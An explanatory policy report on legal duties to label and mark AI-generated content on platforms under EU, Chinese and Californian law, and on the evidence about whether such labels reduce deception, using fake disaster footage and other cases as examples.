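# Transparency requirements for platforms that carry AI-generated content, and the evidence on whether they reduce social losses

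## What transparency duties on platforms are and which losses they target

Transparency duties for AI-generated content are legal requirements to disclose that a machine produced or altered an image, video, recording or text. The European Union, China and California have all enacted them. Some of these duties apply to online platforms, which host and recommend content posted by others, such as Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The European Commission (2026), in *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, said the EU's rules are meant to help people recognise AI content, "reducing the risk of deception and manipulation". However, a platform can attach a label without changing what anybody believes or does.

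### The actors and their duties

Several parties are involved in making, distributing and overseeing AI content. The provider is the company that supplies the generative AI system, such as Google or OpenAI. The deployer, a term from the EU's AI Act of 2024, is a person or organisation that uses such a system, but the definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page excludes anyone engaged in "a personal non-professional activity". A newspaper that generates a picture of a flood is therefore a deployer, but a teenager who makes the same picture for fun is not, although both are creators if they post it. The platform's recommendation system then selects who sees the post, and a regulator checks whether the companies have met their obligations.

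One company can both make an AI tool and run a platform that carries its output. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, reports that X puts a distinct label on output from its tool Grok, and TikTok does the same for CapCut. A platform has little need to detect what its own tool has just made. Labeling gets harder when someone posts the file elsewhere. In the audit, X failed to label test files from CapCut, and YouTube failed to label a video from Grok.

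The most familiar duty on platforms is the visible AI label, which tells users that AI generated or altered the content. After a flash flood on the Nepal–Tibet border in August 2026, a fabricated picture of onlookers and rescue workers appeared on X with a "Made with AI" tag beneath it (Nicholas, 2026, *Fake flood footage inundates social media after Nepal disaster*, a fact check for the Australian news agency AAP). The EU's law on platforms, the Digital Services Act (DSA), lists prominent markings as one way the largest services can reduce the risks of deepfakes. Deepfakes are generated or altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, things or events and falsely appear authentic or truthful.

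A second duty is to detect and keep provenance data, the machine-readable evidence of where a file came from. From January 2027, California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3.1* will require large platforms to check the content they distribute for this data, tell users when it is present, and not knowingly remove it where keeping it is technically feasible.

Another transparency duty is public reporting. Under the DSA, platforms file a "statement of reasons" for their moderation decisions in a public database. Rijsbosch and colleagues tried to count AI labels there but could not, because the database has no filter for labelling decisions. Only Instagram's entries allowed a meaningful breakdown of decisions about "synthetic media", and 99.97% of those were removals or demotions, so outsiders can learn almost nothing from them about what Instagram labelled.

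The last duty is to give researchers and auditors access to data. The DSA provides for this partly through research interfaces, which let approved researchers query a platform automatically. In practice, these interfaces omit the AI labels that ordinary users can see, so Rijsbosch and colleagues scraped posts from the platforms instead. Reporting and access let outsiders check whether the labels and detection work, but they don't change what viewers see.

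### How provenance signals work

The simplest provenance signal is metadata, the text fields stored in an image file alongside the picture. A camera records the date and its model there, and an AI tool can record that it generated the image. Anyone with basic software can edit or delete these fields.

Content Credentials make it much harder to edit a file without detection. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a non-profit body hosted by the Linux Foundation. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) compares a credential to a tamper-evident packet that travels with the file. The generating tool first records which tool made the file, when, and whether AI took part. It then computes a cryptographic hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the content even slightly, and signs the hash and the recorded statements with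 a secret key. A platform can recompute the hash and check the signature against a matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed the content or the statements.

Credentials are therefore hard to forge, but they are easily lost when someone takes a screenshot or exports the file through software that drops metadata. A missing credential proves nothing either way, since the file may equally have come from a tool that never attached one.

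An invisible watermark is a pattern in the content that a detector can read but people do not perceive. Google's SynthID is the best-known example. A watermark can survive a screenshot or a re-recording, but it holds little information, and a determined person can sometimes remove or fake it. C2PA recommends combining credentials and watermarks with fingerprints, which are numbers computed from the content and kept in a database. A platform can use a fingerprint to look up a file that has lost its credential, although the match is probabilistic. C2PA considers none of these techniques sufficient alone.

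Platforms themselves remove some of the signals that identify content as AI-generated. When Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded AI-generated test files to platforms and downloaded them again, most of the signals were gone. Those that remained were the ones that Google's and OpenAI's verification tools can read.

Even a perfect signal of origin would leave some misleading content unmarked, because provenance alone cannot establish that content is accurate, as C2PA concedes in its own explainer. Nicholas found a Facebook video, viewed more than 360,000 times, that was presented as the Nepal disaster but was real footage of a 2021 landslide in Atami, Japan, flipped and given a false caption. Because the footage was real, a platform that applied AI labels correctly would leave it unlabelled. According to Climate Fact Checks' *How To Tell If A Disaster Video Is AI-Generated Or Fake*, the Nepal fabrications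 were "not all, or even mostly, machine-made". This limits what AI labels could achieve in such an event, however well platforms applied them.

### What counts as social loss

Social loss here means the total harm to society from manipulated or unreliable information, including the harm done by the remedy. *Safeguarding access to reliable information in the age of AI*, Şimşek's background paper for the Forum on Information and Democracy, separates process harm (covert or deceptive means of influence) from outcome harm (such as false beliefs, poor decisions and financial loss). Social loss is mostly outcome harm. Someone who objects to covert influence in itself may value a label even if it changes no outcome, so evidence about outcomes will do little to change their view.

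False beliefs are the most obvious part of the loss, but many do little harm until they lead somebody to make a bad decision. Outlook India's *How AI deepfakes are complicating disaster response in China* describes panic buying that followed videos with false claims of widespread power cuts. The OECD's *China Detains and Penalizes Individuals for AI-Generated Flood Disaster Misinformation* (2026) reports that fake flood content disrupted emergency work in several provinces, though its summary is machine-written and does not quantify the disruption.

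In a better-documented case from England, a suspected AI image appeared to show major damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster after a small earthquake in December 2025. According to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025), Network Rail, which runs the track, stopped services over the bridge for about an hour and a half, and 32 trains ran late. The transport minister, Lord Hendy (2025), explained in *Railways*, a written answer to Parliament, that Network Rail treated the picture like any unconfirmed report. It halted trains and sent staff to inspect the bridge, while checking drivers' reports, CCTV and structural sensors. The image could cause delays even if nobody believed it, because staff only had to be unsure whether the bridge was safe. Stopping the trains was probably the right decision given what they knew.

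The work of manipulating people and the work of checking content are therefore both part of the loss. Henry Ajder, an AI expert quoted in PBS's *Phony AI videos of Hurricane Melissa flood social media*, estimated that a video with millions of views could earn its creator a few thousand dollars. That payment only transfers money, but the hours spent making and debunking the fake produce nothing of value. Şimşek stresses that persuasive fakes now take few resources to make, while verification remains slow and resource-intensive.

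Lost trust in true information is harder to count. Şimşek gives the example of a fake broadcast that imitates a real news outlet and reduces confidence in the genuine one. Helberger, Miotto and Cools (2026), in *Understanding AI transparency*, report that labelling news or political content as AI-generated also tends to lower its perceived credibility, regardless of its quality. Seeing labels on some content may also make people more likely to believe unlabelled content, which is called the implied authenticity effect. A labelling duty could therefore reduce deception by labelled posts and still leave society worse off.

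### One flood video, from duty to loss

Once a law imposes a transparency duty, several things must happen for it to reduce social loss. Companies must comply, and labels must reach the content that should have them. The share of this content that is labelled is called coverage. Viewers must then notice the labels and change their beliefs, and then their behaviour, in ways that reduce the loss. One fabricated video from the Nepal flood shows where this process can fail.

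The real flood struck on 26 August 2026 and killed more than 1,000 people. Full Fact's *Fake footage of Nepal-Tibet flood circulates online* describes a video, shared thousands of times, of a wave destroying houses and sweeping away cars. Atkinson, in *AI content masquerades as Nepal flood disaster coverage*, examined what appears to be the same clip on Facebook, captioned "Not a Horror Movie... its Nepal Flash Flood". Tereszcuk (2026), in *Fact Check*, found it on X. The glitches match from one account to the next: red objects that suddenly appear, odd motorbikes, and a building and tree that appear as the camera pans.

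The EU's duty on providers to mark AI output had begun to apply on 2 August, with a four-month grace period for systems already on the market. The person who posted the clip may have had no duty under the AI Act if they acted privately. Google's tool had marked the video anyway, and Full Fact and Atkinson confirmed its SynthID watermark after the video had spread. A platform able to read SynthID could have identified the video as AI-generated. Without such a signal, a platform has to judge from the footage itself, as Tereszcuk did with a statistical detector that rated the clip 97.2% likely to be AI-generated. That rating is good evidence, but a platform that ran such a detector on every upload would also mislabel some real footage.

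None of the three fact-checkers mentions a platform label on this clip, although Nicholas saw labels on other Nepal fakes on Facebook, YouTube and X. Every copy needs its own label, and dozens of accounts had reposted one set of fabricated images. During the Texas floods of July 2025, one fake clip circulated both with an AI label and without, according to *Internet awash with fake AI footage of Texas floods* (Elmas, 2025). Full Fact noted that the TikTok account behind several fake clips had marked similar videos "creator labelled as AI-generated". A Facebook compilation using footage from that account reached almost 6 million views, and the poster insisted in the comments that it was real.

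Even with a label, the wave clip could still have misled viewers. Instagram and YouTube show some AI labels only in the post description, one or two clicks away, and few people scrolling past a disaster clip are likely to look there. Those who do notice the label must still work out what it implies. "AI-generated" is a process-based label, which describes how someone made the content, while a harm-based label, such as "Misleading", warns of its possible effect. A viewer who saw "AI-generated" could take the clip for a reconstruction of something that happened. In this case, viewers were right about the main point, that there had been a terrible flood, and wrong only in believing that this wave hit this street.

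The only behaviour the fact-checks record is sharing. Shahul Hamid Abdul Rahim, a crime analyst quoted in The Star's *AI-generated flood content poses new national security threat, risks panic, say experts* (2025), warned of a worse outcome, that fake flood footage could draw rescuers to the wrong place, but this was a warning and not a measured effect. Share counts are a poor guide to loss. On the available evidence, the wave clip took up some fact-checkers' time, misdirected a lot of attention and perhaps raised some doubt about genuine footage, while the Lancaster picture delayed 32 trains.

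Different kinds of study test different steps, and each has a blind spot.

| Step | Study that can test it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to compliance | Reviews of platform policies; uploads of marked test files | Whether ordinary posts get the same treatment |
| Compliance to coverage | Audits in which experts identify AI content and count the labels | Fakes good enough to fool the experts |
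| Coverage to noticing | Eye-tracking, or recall questions after a mock feed | Attention in people's own feeds |
| Noticing to belief | Randomised experiments with and without a label | Whether the effect lasts outside the experiment |
| Belief to behaviour | Experiments that measure choices as well as beliefs; platform data from before and after a label | Actions away from the platform |
| Behaviour to loss | Records of delays, fraud or emergency calls | What would have happened without the duty |

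Economic models and simulations cover the whole chain at once, but only by assuming values for the steps. A toy calculation shows how much the result depends on those values. Rijsbosch and colleagues found platform labels on 14 of 43 deepfakes in searches on risky topics, so the calculation sets coverage at one third. It also assumes, for illustration, that half of viewers notice a label and that noticing it lowers the share who believe the fake by 33 percentage points. If all the fakes get equal views, belief falls by 5.5 points on average. But if the labels also make the unlabelled two thirds look more authentic, a rise of about 8.3 points in belief in those fakes would cancel the entire reduction.

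## Why legislators require disclosure, and the objections

EU legislators gave their reasons in *Recital 133*, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble. They wrote that people find it increasingly hard to tell synthetic content from authentic content, which raises new risks of misinformation, manipulation at scale, fraud, impersonation and consumer deception. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* list much the same risks. China's labelling measures of 2025 open with broader aims, including the protection of citizens' rights and the public interest.

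Supporters of disclosure make at least five arguments, and evidence against one may not weaken another. For example, finding that labels don't change anyone's beliefs would seriously weaken the claim that they protect viewers from deception, but not the argument that viewers have a right to know.

### Viewers cannot see the difference

A realistic photograph used to be fairly good evidence that somebody had been at the scene with a camera, but it may not be anymore. Disclosure is supposed to restore the information viewers have lost. This argument assumes that people cannot identify generated content by looking at it, and that knowing its origin would help them judge it.

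The first premise has good support. Danes did no better than random guessing when asked which images came from AI, according to a 2025 Danish government report described in Aarhus University's *AU professor leads development of new EU code to ensure transparency*. In *Output Safeguards*, the Transparency Coalition, a campaign group, praises California's AI Transparency Act for requiring developers to post a tool that tells consumers whether the developer's AI made a given file. Such a tool only helps people who are already suspicious enough to use it.

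The second premise is weaker, because viewers at risk of deception need to know whether content is false, meaning that it gives people a wrong idea of the world, and an AI label only shows whether it was generated. The wave clip from the Nepal flood was both generated and false, but the Atami landslide video was recorded and, with its caption, was also false. Generated content can also be true, such as an accurate weather warning written by a chatbot.

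Public discussion often conflates synthetic content with disinformation. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Made by AI?* (2026), a news report on the EU rules, gives their goal as letting Europeans know whether content is "real or fake". *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) treats this conflation as a risk in itself. One harm is that labels can reduce belief in true claims that accompany AI content, an effect Rijsbosch and colleagues note in their review of earlier experiments.

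EU legislators partly anticipated the problem. The European Commission's *Recital 134* requires deployers to visibly label images, audio and video only when the content resembles real people, places or events and "would falsely appear" authentic or truthful. An obvious cartoon therefore needs no label. But the test concerns how the content looks, so a photorealistic AI picture of a flood that really happened would still need one. The duty applies even if the deployer doesn't intend to deceive, according to *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines. Conversely, Rijsbosch and colleagues saw stylised depictions of politicians that could do harm but fell outside the deepfake definition.

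A better reply is that the origin of content can be evidence about whether it is false, even though origin and falsity are different things. Someone who learns that nobody filmed the wave in a clip loses the only reason the clip gave them to believe the wave happened. This reply works well for news footage but less well for text, which readers never took for a recording.

The argument for labels would fail if viewers who saw them were no better at telling true content from false than viewers who didn't. That could happen even if labels changed many beliefs, since people might doubt everything with a label.

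### When most content involves AI

A newer objection is that labels lose their meaning once AI use is normal. That premise appears in the title of a 2026 brief for Denmark's National Centre for AI in Society, *Transparency of AI-Generated Content when AI is the Norm*, by Bechmann, de Vreese, Lewandowsky and seven colleagues. Anja Bechmann chaired the working group on labelling for the EU's voluntary code of practice, with two of her co-authors as vice-chairs. She told Aarhus University that using AI to create content, fully or partially, "has almost become the norm", which makes it hard to design one labelling model for every setting. Such a model would have to settle, for example, whether an influencer must label a beauty filter and whether a shop must label a product photo that AI has brightened.

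Part of the objection is that labels can become less informative as AI-made content becomes more common. Suppose a feed has 1,000 posts, of which 50 are misleading, and every AI-made post is labelled. At first, AI makes 100 of the posts, including 25 of the misleading ones. A labelled post then has a 25% chance of being misleading, compared with about 3% for an unlabelled post, so the label is a useful warning. Later, AI makes 900 of the posts, including 45 of the misleading ones. Labelled and unlabelled posts now each have a 5% chance of being misleading, so the label no longer helps readers judge whether a post is misleading.

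The result depends on honest and dishonest posters adopting AI at the same rate. If AI made all 50 misleading posts in the later feed, just under 6% of labelled posts would be misleading, so a label would still mean little, but readers could be very confident that an unlabelled post was not misleading.

Another objection is that people may learn to ignore labels. In *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise*, Irfan (2026) compares them to cookie banners, which many people now click away without reading. Irfan worries that people will already be ignoring labels by the time an election or a breaking news event makes them matter.

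A single "AI-generated" label also doesn't show how much of the work AI did. It covers both an article lightly edited with AI and one written from a short prompt, and Helberger and colleagues report that readers often assume the AI did everything. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how people talk about "AI slop", found posters trying to separate slop from creative AI work. It concludes that yes-or-no labels give them too little information.

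One response is to label less content. The Commission's guidelines already exempt standard edits such as cropping and colour adjustment, and the duty to visibly label images, audio and video covers only deepfakes. Limiting labels to deepfakes greatly reduces their number. Rijsbosch and colleagues' experts judged 177 posts to be at least partly generated or manipulated, and only 75 of these were deepfakes. The objection is therefore stronger against platforms that label AI content in general than against the EU's deepfake duty.

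Another response is to put more information in each label, such as how the creator used AI and who checked the result. But Bechmann cites research showing that too much information leads users to ignore labels. Irfan would instead have regulators test whether ordinary people can explain what a label means, and whether it makes them trust unlabelled posts too much. Most of the stakeholders in *Regulating Reality* (2025), a study of synthetic media governance, expected all content to include AI elements before long, but wanted to reform labels rather than abandon them. They often suggested adding context to all media, whether or not AI was involved.

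For now this objection is mostly a forecast. In Rijsbosch and colleagues' searches on risky topics, an average of 9% of posts carried an AI label, although the figure for Instagram was already 19%. The objection's claim about attention would be wrong if people who see labels every day understood and used them as well as people who rarely see them. Testing its claim about information would require checking whether misleading posts still involve AI more often than honest ones do.

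### Platforms do not pay for deception

The second argument for legislation is that platforms earn money from engagement, which deceptive posts can attract, while other people bear most of the harm. Economists call such harm an externality and usually predict that a company will do too little to prevent it. Şimşek argues that platforms' business models reward reach and virality over accuracy. Drawing on Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet, Şimşek adds that generative AI weakens the incentive to invest in reliable information, a claim that economists have modeled formally.

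Labels can also directly reduce engagement on platforms. Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* reports that users react more strongly against labels on emotional posts, where, co-author Michael Wessel explains, they expect a real person. A platform that labels thoroughly may therefore lose engagement to one that does not. Creators have a similar reason not to disclose their use of AI.

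However, many platforms introduced labels before any law required them to. Gao and colleagues reviewed 40 popular platforms' policies in spring 2025 and found that 18 had labelling measures, according to Rijsbosch and colleagues. Some platforms' rules went further than the EU's. OnlyFans and the image library Pixabay require users to disclose all AI-generated content, according to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Platforms have their own reasons to label content. Instagram tells users that labelling "helps establish transparency and trust", and losing users' trust is presumably bad for business.

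There are three replies, of which the first seems the most important.

1. A labelling policy is not the same as coverage. In June 2025, more than a year before the AI Act's duties applied, the research group AI Forensics found labels or AI hashtags on only about half of the AI content it identified on TikTok and under a quarter on Instagram. Creators had added most of them.
2. Platforms tend to enforce disclosure rules more loosely than their other content rules, as *Governance of AI-Generated Content* also found.
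3. "Voluntary" is a generous description. The DSA has listed prominent markings as a way to reduce risk since 2022, so the largest platforms knew what regulators wanted. X had no specific AI-labelling measures beyond its Community Notes in January 2026, according to a UK parliamentary briefing that Rijsbosch and colleagues cite, but was applying labels automatically by that summer. The timing fits legal pressure, though it does not prove it.

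The early labels show that platforms would do something, though possibly too little. How much labelling is enough depends on how much good a label does. If labels do almost no good, a platform that labels half its AI content may already be doing enough. It would seriously weaken the incentive argument if platforms labelled just as much in countries that don't require it, or if labels turned out to attract users.

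### A right to know

Some supporters think people are entitled to know what they are looking at, whatever they do with the knowledge. This argument suits people who object to covert influence in itself. It also seems to have public support. Research by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, which Rijsbosch and colleagues cite, found that users generally value AI labels and would prefer to see them on all AI content.

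The legal basis is less clear. Şimşek cites Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which guarantees the freedom to seek, receive and impart information. But that freedom does not by itself oblige anyone to supply information. A duty to disclose requires a further premise, perhaps that it is wrong to let people mistake AI-generated content for a camera's recording or a person's account.

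Critics also ask what the right covers and how people can exercise it. A viewer might care more about who paid for a video than about which software made it. The AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content with a machine-readable signal, but does not expressly require them to make that signal perceptible to humans, and a commentary in IP Stars asks how often anyone checks a detection tool. Helberger and colleagues argue that transparency alone does not empower users, who would also need controls such as a filter for AI content.

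Evidence about behaviour has little bearing on this argument. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found messages about as persuasive with an AI label as without one, but allowed that disclosure could still help people decide what to consume. Because the argument does not rest on the consequences of disclosure, it also cannot show that a duty to disclose is worth its cost. Evidence about understanding could still weaken it. Disclosure would be failing at its own purpose if labels left people with less accurate ideas of how content was made, for example by persuading them that every unlabelled video was authentic.

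### Help for moderators, researchers and regulators

Labels and marks may be useful even if viewers ignore them. *Recital 136* of the EU AI Act describes detection and disclosure as "particularly relevant" to enforcing the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce systemic risks such as disinformation around elections. A platform that reads a provider's mark on upload can label the post, demote it, send it to a moderator or count it in a report. A regulator can then ask why a risky category is growing.

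*When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) finds that the second draft of the EU's code of practice treats labelling less as a notice to users and more as infrastructure for tracking provenance. The draft encourages metadata that identifies the AI system, its provider, the time of generation and, for altered content, the type of change. Few viewers would want to read this metadata, but moderators could use all of it.

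Label fatigue is largely not a problem for this argument, because software reads the metadata instead of people. The main objection is that outsiders still get little usable label data from the DSA's database or the research interfaces. Most of the benefit therefore goes to the platforms, which, on the incentive argument, have too little reason to use the data. CETEP's policy brief *Democracy in AI Mediated Environments* (2026) calls for stronger researcher access, independent audits and better enforcement of the DSA, all of which would help.

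A harder problem is that people who intend to deceive can remove the marks that identify AI content, so a count of marked files mostly covers files from people who weren't trying to deceive anyone. The argument for disclosure would be much weaker if the marks didn't help moderators find harmful AI content faster, or if regulators never acted on the reports.

### Less restrictive than removal

The last argument for disclosure is that a label leaves the post up, so people can still see it and argue about it. A government that wants to limit deception without censoring anyone should therefore prefer disclosure to removal. The law firm Paul Weiss reads Article 50 of the AI Act as a transparency rule, not a restriction (*EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*). The final code of practice also allows special treatment for artistic, satirical and fictional works (European Commission,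 *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*).

A compulsory label can harm the speaker even if it is less restrictive than other measures. American courts can treat it as compelled speech. Publishers also complain of stigma. IO+'s *Read this AI slop* reports that readers dismiss the technology news site's AI-assisted articles before reading them, even though a human always reviews the text. If a label drives away most of an honest author's readers, its effect is closer to demotion than the argument for disclosure assumes.

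The opposite worry is that labels are too weak and may displace stronger remedies. *In Transparency We Trust?* (Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh, 2024), a Mozilla Foundation report, warns that visible labels may do little to prevent or repair harm, especially in sensitive cases. A woman in a fabricated sexual video gains little from a notice that the video is fabricated. Other critics want different remedies. The report behind the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Fractured Reality* (2026) recommends reforming platforms' business models, and musicians quoted in the Danish Artist Association's *New EU rules demand transparency, but music artists still lack rights* want to control how AI uses their recordings and to be paid for that use.

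None of this shows that labels displace other measures. The DSA's rules on illegal content apply alongside the labelling duties, and nearly all of Instagram's reported decisions on synthetic media were removals or demotions. According to CETEP, the Commission had also promised a further law, the Digital Fairness Act, by the end of 2026. If labels do displace other measures, it will probably be because legislators or companies point to them as proof that they have dealt with the problem. An industry participant in *Regulating Reality* described something like this, saying that amid the hype "people just want to see that you've labeled it". Better evidence of displacement would be a drop in removals of harmful deepfakes after a labelling duty began, or a stronger bill that failed because labels already existed.

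## What the law requires of platforms and AI companies

A disclosure law can impose duties on the company that supplies the AI tool, the person who uses it, or the platform that carries the content. China imposes duties on all three. The EU's AI Act covers suppliers and professional users, while platforms fall under an older law that suggests labelling but doesn't require it. California's AI Transparency Act covers suppliers and, from January 2027, large platforms, but places no duty on the person who posts the content.

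### Marks and labels under the EU's AI Act

Article 50(2) of the AI Act, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as AI output. The techniques must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, and providers may take cost into account. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat marking and detection as two requirements and a provider has to meet both, so a mark that nobody outside the company can read is not enough.

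The marking duty covers open-source systems, and it covers providers outside the EU if people use their output there. It applies whether or not the output is realistic, so a picture of a dragon and a fake speech both need a mark. The exemption for standard edits also covers other changes that don't alter the substance, such as correcting grammar, translating a text or removing red-eye from a photograph. Summarising an article does require a mark, as does removing a person from a photograph if that changes its meaning.

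Article 50(4) requires deployers to tell viewers that a deepfake is artificial by the time they first see it. The provider's hidden mark does not meet this requirement, because viewers would need a tool to read it. According to the European Commission, a notice buried under layers of menus doesn't meet it either. Deployers may rely on a platform's labelling tool only if the resulting label is clear and easy to distinguish. A company whose label appears only in the description of an Instagram or YouTube post has therefore probably not met its duty, even if it used the tool correctly.

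Deployers must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. For example, a weather service that posts an AI-written storm warning must label it unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The review must include fact-checking, not just a spell-check. The exemption lapses if an AI system substantially rewrites the text after an editor approves it.

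Both duties took effect on 2 August 2026. The grace period for existing systems, which ended on 2 December, covered only the providers' marks, so deployers got no extra time. Nobody has to label deepfakes made before August. For text, the publication date matters, so an AI-written article from July needs a label if a website first publishes it in September.

The largest gap is probably the exemption for personal use. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that the exemption covers even deepfakes that people spread on social media, although the Commission's draft guidelines had taken a stricter view of those that individuals post publicly. A person who regularly earns money from the activity counts as a professional, so an influencer must label a deepfake that a hobbyist with as many followers could post without a label. Accounts that regularly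 make money from fabricated disaster footage would also count as deployers. Regulators may struggle to identify these accounts, but platforms that pay creators for views know which accounts they pay.

The exemption covers only the user. The provider must still mark the output, even when the user is making a deepfake for a family Christmas card, one of the Commission's examples.

### The four criteria for a deepfake

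The guidelines split the AI Act's definition of a deepfake into four criteria, and content must meet all of them. The content must closely resemble its subject; the subject must be "existing"; the subject must be a person, object, place, entity or event; and the content must falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful.

The European Commission's guidelines interpret "existing" in the EU AI Act's definition of a deepfake to include anything that could plausibly exist or have existed. An invented person or a flood that never happened therefore counts, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. Legal scholars had disagreed about the word's scope, because a strict reading would limit deepfakes to identifiable people, places and events. The Commission's broader reading makes sense because a fabricated flood can deceive people without showing any particular street, but the guidelines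 are not binding and the EU's Court of Justice could still interpret the word more narrowly.

The last criterion depends on how content appears to its likely audience, not to an average viewer. A clip that children or older people are likely to see may meet the criterion if it would mislead them. Context can also exclude realistic content from the definition. Filmgoers expect artificial backgrounds, so a real actor on an AI-generated prairie is not a deepfake, but a fully AI-generated actor probably is. The Commission also counts an advertisement as a deepfake if it uses AI to make a product look better than it is.

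A deepfake in an "evidently" artistic, satirical or fictional work still needs disclosure, but the disclosure can take a form that doesn't spoil the work. The ordinary rule applies if the audience might not recognise the satire, or if the clip is both informative and creative.

A label does not make unlawful content lawful, and for some content the EU no longer relies on disclosure. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, bans AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It also bans systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. The bans partly address critics' worry that labels would replace stronger remedies.

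### The code of practice and the EU icons

The AI Act does not tell companies which watermark to use or where on the screen to put a label. On 10 June 2026, the European Commission announced a voluntary code of practice that companies can use to show that they comply with the Act (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026).

Providers that sign the code generally agree to use at least two layers of marking. One is digitally signed metadata recording that AI generated or altered the file, and the other is an invisible watermark. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text needs neither. The European Commission lets signatories use a different technique, or just one, if they can prove that their approach works at least as well.

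Under the code, deployers must make labels noticeable in normal viewing conditions and embed them in the content itself unless the interface can display them on top, according to Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The Commission offers three free icons: a basic one, one for fully AI-generated content and one for human-made content partly modified with AI, according to PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline* (2026). In the Commission's user tests, people recognised the basic icon more readily when a word such as "modified" accompanied it, according to CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content*. The icons are optional, and using one does not prove that a deployer has complied.

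By 18 November the code had 266 signatories, of which 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers (European Commission, 2026). Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed as providers. ByteDance, which owns CapCut, and xAI, which makes Grok, are not on the published list. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties, but they must show in some other way that they meet them, for instance by comparing their own measures with the code's, and can expect more questions from regulators.

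### Platforms under the Digital Services Act

A platform that only hosts other people's content is not a deployer under the AI Act. The Act does not oblige such platforms to preserve marks and labels or to help users detect AI content, though the European Commission "strongly encouraged" them to do both. A platform does have duties under the Act if it supplies its own image generator, which makes it a provider, or uses AI to make a deepfake for its own advertising, which makes it a deployer.

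Hosted content falls mainly under the Digital Services Act. The Act requires platforms with more than 45 million average monthly users in the EU, including Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, to reduce systemic risks. Article 35(1)(k) lists prominent markings for deepfakes as a measure for doing this, along with an easy way for users to indicate such content.

The Commission says platforms "may adopt" the listed measures, so labelling is not compulsory. A platform must still reduce the risk, but it could do so in another way, such as by demoting deepfakes, as long as its response is reasonable, proportionate and effective.

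Even so, regulators could question a large platform that labelled no AI content. Rijsbosch and colleagues point to the Commission's 2024 election guidelines, which recommend that platforms label deepfakes clearly and keep the labels when users share the content again. Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have also made commitments on manipulative uses of AI under the EU's 2025 Code of Conduct on Disinformation. The DSA also requires platforms to enforce their own terms, so if a platform tells creators to label AI content, regulators have a reason to check whether it applies that rule.

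The DSA measure is broader than the AI Act's label in two respects. It covers deceptive content made with any tool, including ordinary editing software. It also makes no exception for private individuals, because it applies to what the platform shows, regardless of who made it. The AI Act doesn't require anyone to put a visible label on a deepfake made by a private individual, so whether viewers see a label depends on the platform's rules and on how strictly the Commission interprets the duty to reduce risk.

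### China's chain of labels

The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued the *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* in March 2025, and the rules took effect on 1 September 2025. They distinguish explicit labels, which people can see or hear, from implicit labels, which are embedded in the file's data. Services that generate realistic content must generally add both. On a video, the explicit label must appear on the opening frame and in a suitable place around the player. A mandatory national standard sets out the details, including that the opening label must last at least two seconds. The implicit label, stored in the metadata, identifies the content as synthetic and records the service that made it and a reference number.

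Platforms must then check the metadata of what users upload, with one of three results:

- If the metadata shows that AI generated the content, the platform must say so in a prominent label.
- If there is no such metadata but the user declares the content to be AI-generated, the platform must label it as possibly generated.
- If there is neither metadata nor a declaration, but the platform finds a visible AI label or other traces of generation, it must label the content as suspected.

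Under this design, the platform still has a duty to label content after someone deletes the metadata. But the platform must sometimes guess, and a "suspected" label on a real video could damage the video's credibility. Neither the EU nor California requires platforms to label content they only suspect is AI-generated.

Users, including private individuals, must declare AI content when they post it. The measures also forbid anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding the labels. Users can ask a provider for a file without the visible label, and the provider may agree if it has told the user about the duty to label and keeps a record for at least six months. The implicit label stays in the file, so the platform can still find it if the user posts the file without a declaration.

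### California's provenance rules

California passed its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, in 2024. In 2025, AB 853 delayed the act's start from January to 2 August 2026 and added duties for platforms. SB 942 applies to providers of publicly accessible generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio. The disclosure gives the provider's name, the system and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. Providers must also offer users a visible label and give the public a free detection tool. Unlike the EU's marking duty, the law does not cover text.

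In California, users can therefore decline the visible label, even on a realistic fake, and the AI Transparency Act doesn't require them to disclose anything when they post.

From 1 January 2027, social media, file-sharing and mass-messaging platforms and search engines with more than two million monthly users must detect, disclose and keep provenance data. They must tell users when the data reliably shows that AI generated or substantially altered the content, and let users inspect the data. From January 2028, makers of cameras, phones and other recording devices must give buyers the option of including provenance data in what they record, which could help people prove that their footage is real.

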